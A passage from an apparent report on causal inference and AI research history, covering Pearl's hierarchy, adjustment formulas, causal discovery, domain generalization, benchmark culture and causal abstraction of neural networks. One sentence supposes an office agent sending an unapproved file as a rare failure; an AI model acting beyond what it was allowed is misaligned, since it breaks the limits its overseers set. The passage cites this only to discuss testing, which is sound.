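Pearl distinguished three kinds of question: what people see, what would happen if they acted, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) answers all three with one invented model of a drug. In it, 25% of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. High blood pressure affects 95% of the resistant patients and none of the others. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

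| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Acting | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
| Imagining | Of the patients who died without the drug, what share would have lived with it? | About 2% |

The drug looks good in the records because most of the people who got it were resistant. Giving it to everyone would save only the resistant quarter. If nobody took it, the survivors would be 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the rest:

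0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

No experiment can answer the last question in the table, because nobody can bring the dead patients back and treat them. But the answer can be calculated from the model, which specifies whether each type of patient would survive with the drug and without it. The same reasoning shows that about 89% of the patients who survived without the drug would have died with it. The doctors were choosing well, since 44% of patients survive under their policy, more than if they treated everyone or no one.

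### Adjusting the kidney-stone results

To find out what would happen if every patient had open surgery, one has to remove the doctors' influence on who gets it. The back-door adjustment formula does this:

P(result | do(treatment)) = Σ P(result | treatment, size) × P(size)

The sum runs over small and large stones. The ordinary success rate for a treatment has almost the same formula, except that it weights each size by P(size | treatment), the share of that size among the patients who got that treatment. About 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients. The adjustment gives both treatments the same mix, that of all 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones and 49% large:

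Open surgery: 81/87 × 0.51 + 192/263 × 0.49 = 83.3%

Keyhole surgery: 234/270 × 0.51 + 55/80 × 0.49 = 77.9%

So open surgery is 5.4 percentage points ahead, whereas in the raw figures it is 4.6 points behind. A patient might still prefer keyhole surgery because it has fewer complications.

The formula is valid only if the variables in the sum meet two conditions. None of them may be an effect of the treatment, and together they must block every "back door", which is a path between treatment and result that starts with an arrow into the treatment. The only back door here runs through stone size. Adjusting for every available variable is unsafe. Suppose the table's rows had divided patients by whether they bled heavily after the operation, instead of by stone size, with the same numbers. If keyhole surgery succeeds more often because it causes less bleeding, adjusting for bleeding would remove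 part of its real benefit. The bottom row would then be the right one to use, and the advice would be reversed.

The diagram therefore adds information that is missing from the data, in a form that people can dispute. *Confounding* raises the objection that experienced surgeons may have been available for only some operations, which could have affected both the choice of treatment and its result. Accounting for this might reverse the conclusion again. Choosing treatments at random would rule out such hidden influences, because nothing about the patient or the surgeon would then affect who gets which operation.

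Managers could easily make the same mistake about AI oversight. If the office's closely reviewed files drew more complaints than the others, the partners might conclude that review does harm, when the complaints were higher because they had been reviewing the most difficult files.

Stone size is an easy case. For harder diagrams, Pearl developed a set of rules called the do-calculus, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl's *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* sets out exactly which questions about interventions people can answer from observational studies. The methods are sound and complete, meaning that for a given diagram they find a correct formula whenever one exists and otherwise report that none does. Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine of this kind, which takes a question, assumptions and data, and reports whether the question can be answered from them. Like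 the older semantic parsers, it can return no answer instead of a wrong one. But the guarantee depends on the diagram. If the diagram leaves out a relevant cause, such as the surgeons, the engine can return a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong.

### What observations leave open

More data would not remove the need for a diagram. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level of Pearl's hierarchy leaves some questions at the higher levels unanswered, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. In particular, observational data alone almost never settle all the questions about interventions. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

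A small example by the same researchers shows how this happens. Two fair coins determine everything about a patient. In one model, the first coin decides whether the patient gets a treatment, the second decides whether the patient recovers, and the treatment does nothing. In a rival model, the coins work like this:

| Coins | Treated? | Recovers? | Would recover if everyone were treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
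| Tails, tails | Yes | No | No |
| Tails, heads | No | No | Yes |
| Heads, tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In both models, half the treated patients and half the untreated ones recover, so a hospital's records would look the same under either model, however many patients it had. But treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at 1/2 in the model where the treatment does nothing and raises it to 3/4 in the other. Ibeling and Icard (2021) used topology to reach a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They showed that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a topological term for a negligibly small set.

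The theorem does not rule out learning about causes from observations. It shows that people have to add assumptions, as the kidney-stone calculation did.

### Algorithms that look for the diagram

A doctor can draw a causal diagram for kidney stones, but nobody knows enough to draw one for thousands of genes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have written discovery algorithms that try to infer the diagram from data. The PC algorithm, for example, tests which variables become independent once others are held fixed, and keeps the diagrams that fit the results. Several diagrams often fit equally well. The pattern of independence is the same whether A affects B and B affects C, or C affects B and B affects A.

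These algorithms also need assumptions. A common one is that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, which would have been risky to assume about the London hospitals. Another, called faithfulness, is that effects never cancel out exactly. Suppose exercise makes people lighter by burning energy and heavier by making them hungry. If the two effects balanced, exercise and weight would look unrelated, and the algorithm would leave out a real connection. Exact balance is unlikely when the strengths of effects are random, but some systems are designed to produce it. A good thermostat, for example, adjusts the heating to cancel the weather's effect on a room's temperature. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, note that faithfulness is untestable.

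Their own discovery was more embarrassing for the field. Researchers seldom know the true diagram behind real data, so they usually test discovery algorithms on simulated data. In 2018 an algorithm called NOTEARS turned the search for a diagram into a smooth optimisation problem, similar to training a neural network, and did remarkably well on such tests. A later algorithm, GOLEM, did too. Reisach and colleagues found a simple explanation. Suppose B = wA + noise, where w is the strength of A's effect on B. Then the variance of B, a measure of how widely its values spread, is

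Var(B) = w² × Var(A) + Var(noise)

If w is 1.5 and A and the noise each have a variance of 1, B has a variance of 3.25. In typical simulations, variance builds up this way from causes to effects. Reisach and colleagues measured how often a path in the diagram ran from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. In their simulated data, the average was above 94%.

They then wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and uses ordinary regression to predict each one from those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled all the variables to have the same variance, those two algorithms no longer recovered the true diagram. A method that depends on variance is of little use in practice, because switching from metres to yards changes the variance without changing what causes what. On real measurements of proteins in cells, the agreement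 between variance and causal order was only 57%, compared with 50% by chance, and no algorithm consistently did best.

This result doesn't affect every discovery method, since PC and some other older algorithms ignore the scale of the data. But Reisach and colleagues suspect that current algorithms may do no better than naive ones on real datasets. Rescaling the data doesn't make simulated tests reliable either, because other accidental patterns remain. So far, there is much weaker support for inferring causal diagrams from large datasets than for the methods that use a diagram people already have.

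### Why an ordinary test set cannot reward causal knowledge

Machine-learning researchers usually set aside part of their data for testing, so the test cases come from the same source as the training data. A model f that predicts y from x then has an expected error of

Σ P(x, y) × loss(f(x), y)

where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. This depends on how often each combination of x and y occurs in the source. Nothing in it depends on what would happen if somebody changed x. In the example with the coins, any program that predicts recovery would get the same score whether or not the treatment works.

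Causal knowledge can even lower a program's score on a prediction test. Suppose two programs predict a kidney patient's chance of success from the treatment alone. One uses the observed success rates of 78.0% and 82.6%, and the other uses the adjusted rates of 83.3% and 77.9%. On new patients whose doctors choose treatments in the same way, the mean squared error would be about 0.158 with the observed rates and 0.160 with the adjusted ones, so the program that ranks the treatments wrongly would score slightly better. If the hospitals began choosing treatments by coin toss, the program with the adjusted rates would score better.

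A program that was also given the stone size would predict better than both, and its predictions would include the success rates needed for the adjustment. Its score still wouldn't show whether stone size influenced the treatment or resulted from it. So although high scores on such benchmarks were good evidence that neural networks predict well, they showed almost nothing about whether the networks could replace causal models.

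### Learning what stays the same

A fairer test takes its data from a source where conditions have changed. Causal relations should hold up better than coincidences under such changes. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called invariant risk minimization. It uses data from several sources, or domains, and looks for features of the input for which the same simple classifier works best in every domain.

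Their demonstration used handwritten digits, coloured so that in training, colour predicted the label better than shape did. The link between colour and label was reversed in the test domain, so a network that relied on colour rather than shape would fail there.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, checked whether such methods help in general. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each cover several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They compared plain training, which simply minimises the average error on all the training data, with eight methods designed for changing conditions. Each time, they hid one domain and trained on the others. The whole study took 45,900 neural networks. The results depended somewhat on how the researchers chose each method's settings:

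| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | Invariant risk minimization | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that plain training did well because they used a larger network, varied the training images and tuned the settings carefully. These ordinary improvements helped more than the special methods did. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, supported the finding with theory and further experiments. They recommend plain training with a limit on the model's complexity.

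The coloured digits are the most informative case because we know which feature is misleading. With settings chosen on the training domains, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. With settings chosen on the hidden domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. The method could find the stable feature, but only if it was tuned on data from the conditions it was meant to handle. A user who doesn't know what will change has no such data, so this is a serious practical failure.

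Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that their result did not refute earlier work, and they doubted that the datasets were the right ones. Someone who wants to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons, and it isn't obvious that a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify them. They would have preferred medical images from different hospitals. They also pointed out that every method, including plain training, relies on an untestable assumption about what stays the same across domains. Most of the methods were not especially causal, since several just make the features statistically similar across domains.

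Some causal researchers responded with better methods. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports an average accuracy of 65.4% on the coloured digits, compared with 52.7% for plain training. Nearly all of the gain came from the domain with the reversed colours, where accuracy rose from 21.1% to 59.9%. The improvement is large, but the dataset was built to contain exactly the problem the method addresses.

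Others replied that the comparison missed the main point. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) argues that some of the hard open problems of machine learning are intrinsically related to causality. In an interview, Pearl (2022) distinguished identification, working out which formula answers a causal question, from estimation, computing that formula from data. He said machine learning excels at estimation but is "almost helpless" at identification. This reply is convincing about the kidney stones, since even perfectly accurate estimates of the success rates would not have shown which ones to average. But it doesn't defend invariant risk minimization, which was meant to make better predictions under new conditions and was outscored at that task.

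### Language models and causal questions

Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that researchers had accomplished with causal models and that systems learning only associations could not do. Language models complicate this argument because the text they learn to predict includes reports of experiments, medical textbooks and people's explanations of why things happened. A model that has read about a randomised trial has evidence about an intervention, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't prove that it must fail at causal questions.

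*METER* (2026) tests these models on finding causes in a given context, on predicting the effects of interventions, and on counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened otherwise. People averaged 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0% on these tasks. Models' scores typically fell steeply from the simpler questions to the counterfactual ones. Scores declined less for models trained to reason at length, and other models could match them on finding causes but not on the harder tasks. Larger models generally did better, though how much better depended on the kind of question. Scaling and newer training methods thus seem to be reducing a weakness that Pearl expected to be permanent, but they have reduced it unevenly.

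Two other papers try to explain the weakness. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes it to the need to detect that a counterfactual question has changed a premise and then reason consistently under the new one. A model that has seen many ordinary versions of a question can slip back into the familiar answer. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. For some families of causal models, a description of fixed length can answer every question about observations, but answering questions about interventions requires a description that grows with the square of the number of variables. Training that rewards only good predictions of observations does not reward learning the longer description. This is a worst case, and nobody knows how closely ordinary text resembles it.

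Agents could also get causal evidence by experimenting, which a model that only reads cannot do. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how well they acquire such evidence and act on it. An agent gets the same score for a right answer whether it reasoned from a causal model, remembered a similar case or guessed. If it also supplied a causal diagram, a doctor could at least see whether it had left out a relevant factor, such as the surgeons.

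## 1987–2022: how test scores, hardware and funding narrowed the field

Scores on ordinary test sets became the main way of judging AI research, even though they provide little evidence of whether a program contains a causal model, a readable formula or a proof. The change began in speech recognition, where researchers had lost most of their American funding and needed a way to win it back.

Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, traces the loss of funding to John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a committee he chaired persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation. In 1969 Pierce published a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment," because researchers built elaborate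 systems and learned nothing definite from them.

Other AI researchers had better luck with funding for a while. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. In the 1980s, many of DARPA's managers lacked the expertise to assess this work, so they judged it by how nervous the speakers looked and how the other grantees reacted, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews, archives and publication counts.

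In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest instead. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had not seen, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. All teams would have to share their methods. Jelinek's group at IBM already compared its own algorithms in much the same way. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. The collapse of the expert systems market soon made researchers in other areas more willing to accept the same terms.

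### The contests of 1987 and 1988

Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system called ANGEL. The engineering company BBN entered BYBLOS, which used hidden Markov models. These treat each speech sound as a chain of hidden states, with probabilities for moving from one state to the next and for the acoustic measurements that each state produces. A training program estimates the probabilities from recordings and their transcripts, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins. The recogniser then looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

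P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how likely people are to say them. Suppose a stretch of sound fits "chips" with probability 0.03 and "ships" with 0.02. The test used questions about a navy, where "ships" might have a probability of 0.2 after "how many", and "chips" only 0.001. The products are 0.00003 for "chips" and 0.004 for "ships", so the recogniser outputs "ships" even though "chips" fits the sound better.

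Koch and Peterson report that the statistical system won narrowly in 1987, to everyone's surprise, and decisively in 1988, when five more teams took part. The narrow first win is poor evidence that the statistical method was better, because the two systems were tested on different tasks. According to the official record, Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988), BBN tested its statistical system in March 1987 on 100 sentences from four speakers, after training it on each speaker's voice. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers, using a system meant to work for anyone, which is a much harder task. BBN's own final report, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), puts the error rate for systems without such individual training at two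 to three times the rate for systems with it.

The evidence soon improved. For the June 1988 tests, the organisers chose the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers for both kinds of system. BBN's word error rate was 3.4% on the new set, compared with 7.5% in October 1987. The most convincing result came from Carnegie Mellon itself, where the laboratory had explored both knowledge engineering and statistical learning, according to Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* (1989). Its statistical system, Sphinx, recognised about 96% of words without training on the speaker's voice.

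Hand-written knowledge still contributed a lot to these results. BYBLOS had a pronunciation dictionary that people had edited, and its accuracy depended heavily on a grammar that limited which words could follow each other. For four speakers recorded outside BBN in early 1987, Schwartz and colleagues give these figures:

| Word sequences the grammar allowed | Typical number of possible next words | Words recognised |
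|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 65% |
| Pairs of words that occur in the prepared sentence patterns | 60 | 89.9% |
| Only the prepared sentence patterns | 10 | 97.8% |

The strict grammar had the best score because the test sentences came from the same patterns as the grammar. People who made up their own questions with the same vocabulary often said things the grammar did not allow. Even a more general set of rules covered only about 75% of one collection of new sentences. A statistical grammar avoids this problem by allowing every word sequence and making some less probable than others.

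Some expert knowledge made speech recognition worse. BBN's researchers expected rules for alternative pronunciations to help, but their system worked best with one pronunciation per word. Extra pronunciations made different words look more alike, and the statistical models already captured most of the variation. Sphinx also improved dramatically when its builders took BBN's advice and removed the alternatives.

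### What the word score left out

The scoring program lined up the system's output with the correct sentence and counted the words that were wrong, missing or added. If the speaker said "Isn't the maximum speed thirty" and the system wrote "Is not max speed thirty", the program would match "is" with "isn't", "not" with "the" and "max" with "maximum", and count three errors in five words. The 60% error rate would look bad, although a listener would have understood the question. Pallett knew about such cases. The software could accept synonyms, but the rules for the official score didn't allow it.

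Even a crude score settled arguments better than no score. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the researcher Bob Moore recalls first hearing Jelinek describe the statistical approach in 1984 and being sure it could not be useful. He began to appreciate it about five years later, after often meeting Jelinek at gatherings, including DARPA's. Liberman adds that common tests made it easier for newcomers to join the field and gave funders proof of gradual progress, though many researchers complained that constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

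According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Without this arrangement, there would probably have been less speech research of any kind, so it would be unfair to compare the arrangement with generous support for every approach.

### How accuracy displaced other values

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks gradually led researchers to judge methods by predictive accuracy alone, instead of by the many qualities scientists value. In the 1990s this had not gone far. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning required algorithms to use limited computing time and few examples, and Vladimir Vapnik's theory favoured simple models. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which method learned most from little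 data. Decision trees, Bayesian networks and other methods were also close enough in accuracy that researchers could choose between them on other grounds.

That changed after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. Other methods could not make nearly as much use of big datasets and graphics chips, so they fell further behind as both improved. Researchers who needed a record score to publish had good reason to make small changes to the best existing network, and tables of accuracy largely replaced learning curves.

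In a later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson call the relationship between benchmarks and deep learning a symbiosis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, the main strength of large networks. Because the networks were so opaque, reviewers also found it hard to judge them by anything except their scores.

To check this account against data, Koch and Peterson searched some 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches, and estimated how fast papers on each appeared. Deep learning output began to rise sharply in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson write that the others "effectively faded away", but explain in a footnote that they mean a loss of relative importance in a fast-growing field. If a method accounts for 200 of 2,000 papers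 one year and 200 of 10,000 a few years later, its share falls from 10% to 2% even though nobody has stopped working on it.

Koch and Peterson plotted only machine learning approaches, so their counts are indirect evidence about expert systems, verification, planning and semantic parsing. Their list of conferences also leaves out the main specialist meetings on planning and program verification. The plotted approach closest to the research lines in this report is Bayesian networks, from which causal modelling grew. The counts support the claim that machine learning narrowed, but they don't measure how many people stopped writing planners or proving programs correct.

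### Computation, chips and money

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a simpler explanation in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it win by a large margin in the long run. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. BBN's experience with pronunciation rules fits the pattern well.

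In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton named learning and search as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation. Planners and proof tools rely on search, so his argument counts against the knowledge that people have to write for them, not against the tools as a group. Sutton was writing about performance and did not claim that the best-performing systems would be easier to inspect.

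Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that an idea may win because it suits existing chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. They need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run at the same time, and graphics chips, developed for video games, did these faster than ordinary processors. Koch and Peterson note that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. The big difference was scale, with about 10,000 parameters in LeNet and 60 million in AlexNet.

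According to BBN's report, the company's engineers first wrote BYBLOS on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for symbolic AI programs. Many experiments took so long that the machines usually broke down before they finished. In 1988 the team rewrote the system in another language for ordinary workstations, where it ran about ten times as fast. They could then try richer acoustic measurements and tune the settings, and the error rate fell by half. So for a time, hardware that favoured symbolic AI held back a statistical method that was already doing well.

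Software can also narrow a field. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. One recalled that their group spent about 90% of its time reimplementing other people's papers. Free software packages removed most of that work, but only for the methods they supported. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited the paper on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Some only mentioned it, but no other paper had come close to that share in any year.

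Corporate funding reinforced the trend. Koch and Peterson estimate that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. These companies already had the data and computers that large networks need. Scaling also suited how they manage risk. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict a breakthrough.

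These explanations are compatible. Cheaper computation made scaling possible, the chips determined which methods could scale, and companies paid for scaling because it worked predictably. But they explain the decline of some research lines much better than others. The cost of human labour better explains the decline of planning and expert systems, since different chips would not have turned the pixels of Atari games into facts a planner could use, or extracted MYCIN's rules from doctors.

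### What researchers remember

Quanta Magazine's oral history of NLP (2025) includes people who had spent years on methods that language models overtook. In 2020 Christopher Callison-Burch got early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 and tried it on the subjects of recent students' dissertations. It seemed possible to reproduce five years of a student's work with it in a month. Christopher Potts, a linguist, gave the same model logic questions, expecting to show colleagues that it had only memorised its answers. After several attempts, he had to admit to them that it was "much more than a party trick".

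Such testimony is fairly strong evidence that the networks really were better at these tasks, because the researchers who gave it had reasons to hope for the opposite result. Raymond Mooney, who had helped build the semantic parsers CHILL and COCKTAIL, still considers the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, conceptually wrong for language, but he concedes that it can do amazing things after training on a lot of data. Sam Bowman, who checked the entries for a popular leaderboard, noticed that more and more of the gains came from old or simple ideas applied at a larger scale, much as Sutton would have predicted.

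Other recollections describe pressure to conform. Anna Rogers remembers a research group deciding to work on BERT because everyone else was, and thinking, "Who am I to say that the field is wrong?" Julian Michael says that researchers dropped many projects when BERT appeared. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues complained that once a technique shows promise, "everything else gets abandoned", and another thought that reviewers punish people who try to break with the dominant approach. The flat publication counts suggest that "abandoned" is too strong for machine learning as a whole, though it may be accurate for particular topics.

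The interviewees disagreed sharply about benchmarks. Some missed the days when funders backed odd ideas that did not score well at first. Others said measurement had freed the field from techniques that people liked for their elegance but that didn't work well. Nearly all now find benchmarks insufficient, though many still think them necessary. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed mostly people at North American institutions, and only those with at least three publications, so researchers whose line of work disappeared before they could establish themselves are largely missing.

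### Neural networks had lost before

People who think symbolic methods lost unfairly can point to the history of neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple learning machine that attracted a lot of publicity. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that it could not solve certain easy problems. A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the sum is greater than a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

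| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | Yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | Yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

The two middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition, so training cannot find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

A network with one more layer solves the problem easily. One unit in the middle detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit activates only when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers lacked a good way to train such networks, and most lost interest until 1986, when David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Neural networks lost popularity again around 2000 because they were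 slow and difficult to train. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees blame benchmarks for this second decline, saying that funders did not support ideas that scored poorly at first.

The theorem refuted a claim about one simple kind of network, and researchers gave up on a much broader idea. A line of research can therefore lose most of its support and still be right about something important, but this doesn't mean that other neglected lines will return. Neural networks came back because researchers gained the training method, faster chips and large labelled datasets they had lacked. A revival of symbolic methods is more plausible where somebody can name what has been missing, such as the labour needed to write proofs and rules.

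The episode is also a point in favour of benchmarks. Koch and Peterson describe Minsky as feeling threatened by Rosenblatt's publicity, and the early field as a set of rival schools with no agreed way to resolve their disputes. A shared test would have given people who improved the perceptron a way to prove the sceptics wrong, as one did for AlexNet's builders in 2012, though it would not have saved the basic perceptron.

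### The charge of alchemy

At the 2017 NeurIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award for a ten-year-old paper on training an earlier kind of model efficiently. In their acceptance speech, they recalled how strictly the conference used to demand mathematical guarantees and compared deep learning to alchemy. They granted that alchemy had produced useful things, such as medicines and glass, but complained that people were building systems for health care and public debate without understanding why the methods worked or when they would fail.

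Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied angrily. He wrote that sticking to methods because they have a theory, while ignoring others that work better, is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a much better image recogniser because it lacks a theory, since engineers have often built useful machines before scientists could explain them.

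But LeCun assumes people can tell which method works better. A large test set shows this well for photographs. It is much less reliable for rare failures, such as an office agent sending an unapproved file. Rahimi and Recht's complaint is strongest in such cases, though a theory of training would help only if it covered the behaviour people worry about.

### Where transparency cost little accuracy

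The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin challenged the assumption that people have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS learned the following rule list from records in Florida:

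1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can check whether a clerk entered the wrong number of offences, or argue that courts should not treat men and women differently. Rudin reports that simple and complex models often perform similarly on well-prepared tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns where each entry has a clear meaning.

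This is a counterexample to the idea that opaque models are always justified by their accuracy, but a limited one. Neither model was right much more than about two-thirds of the time, so the example may partly show that nobody can predict arrests well from such records. The rules also came from a learning algorithm, which avoided the interviews that made expert systems expensive. And the method depends on columns such as age and prior offences, while neural networks gained most on images and text, which have no such columns.

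### How quickly expert opinion dates

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas). An even larger share doubted that neural networks alone could match or surpass human intelligence.

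Experts have a poor record of predicting AI progress, having been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2017 the linguist Thomas McCoy's research team dismissed transformers as a passing trend. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, a survey of NLP researchers included the statement that scaling could solve practically any important problem. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the survey's statements sounded like the work of "nutcases".

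By late 2026, systems built on large neural networks had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and language models had caught up with specialised planners on difficult tasks. These results weigh heavily against treating the 2025 survey as evidence that neural networks could not reason well. Some weaknesses remain, such as the drop in most models' scores on counterfactual questions. The results also don't settle whether neural networks are enough on their own. Several of the new proofs came with versions that symbolic software, in the form of a proof assistant, could check.

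## 2019–2026: causal methods applied to trained networks and to agents' incentives

Researchers have also applied causal modelling to neural networks. In one respect, networks are much easier to study than hospital patients, because a researcher with access to a network can change any number inside it and run it again on the same input, whereas nobody could go back and give a kidney patient the other operation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues note in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that the usual problem of unobserved causes therefore does not arise. However, a large network contains billions of numbers, and a list of what each one does would not help anybody understand it.

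Other researchers draw causal diagrams of an agent's situation to help them work out what the agent would have reason to influence. They can do this before the agent is trained.

### Swapping intermediate results

Geiger and colleagues proposed causal abstraction, a method for testing a guess about how a network might do its task. The researcher writes the guess as a small, readable causal model and looks for places in the network that could correspond to the model's variables. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one input while replacing some of its internal values with the ones it produced for another input. If the guess is right, the output should change in the way the causal model predicts.

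Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z, so the causal model has an intermediate variable S = x + y. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores S at a location L. The test goes like this:

1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the values at L. If the guess is right, they encode 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, which normally gives 6, but put the recorded values at L.
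3. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. These two inputs can't distinguish a network that adds x and y first from one that adds y and z first, because 1 + (5 + 6) is also 12. Recording L from the input 4, 5, 9 instead would separate them:

| What L really holds | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 9 |
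|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Single-digit numbers give a million possible pairs of inputs, and the causal model is exactly right only if its predictions hold for all of them. In practice, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

In probing, an older method, researchers train a second program to read a variable from the network's internal values. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it measures how the internal values affect the output.

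They also tried the method on a harder task, deciding how pairs of sentences like "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" are logically related. A network based on BERT got 88% right, and an older design got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic that generated the dataset, while the older one showed no sign of it. Test scores alone could not have revealed this, since a network can reach right answers in many ways.

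### Looking for a direction

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and each neuron may contribute to several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches the space of neuron values for a direction that represents the variable.

Suppose L consists of two neurons, and the network stores S as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. For the input 1, 2, 3 the neurons have the values (1, 3), which encode 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. For 4, 5, 6 they have the values (7, 6), which encode 4.2 + 4.8 = 9. Swapping only the first neuron would give an S of 6.6, and swapping only the second would give 5.4. Swapping both would give 9 but would also carry over anything else the two neurons store. DAS changes only the part that lies along the direction a =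 (0.6, 0.8):

new values = b + ((s − b) · a) a = (1, 3) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 7.8)

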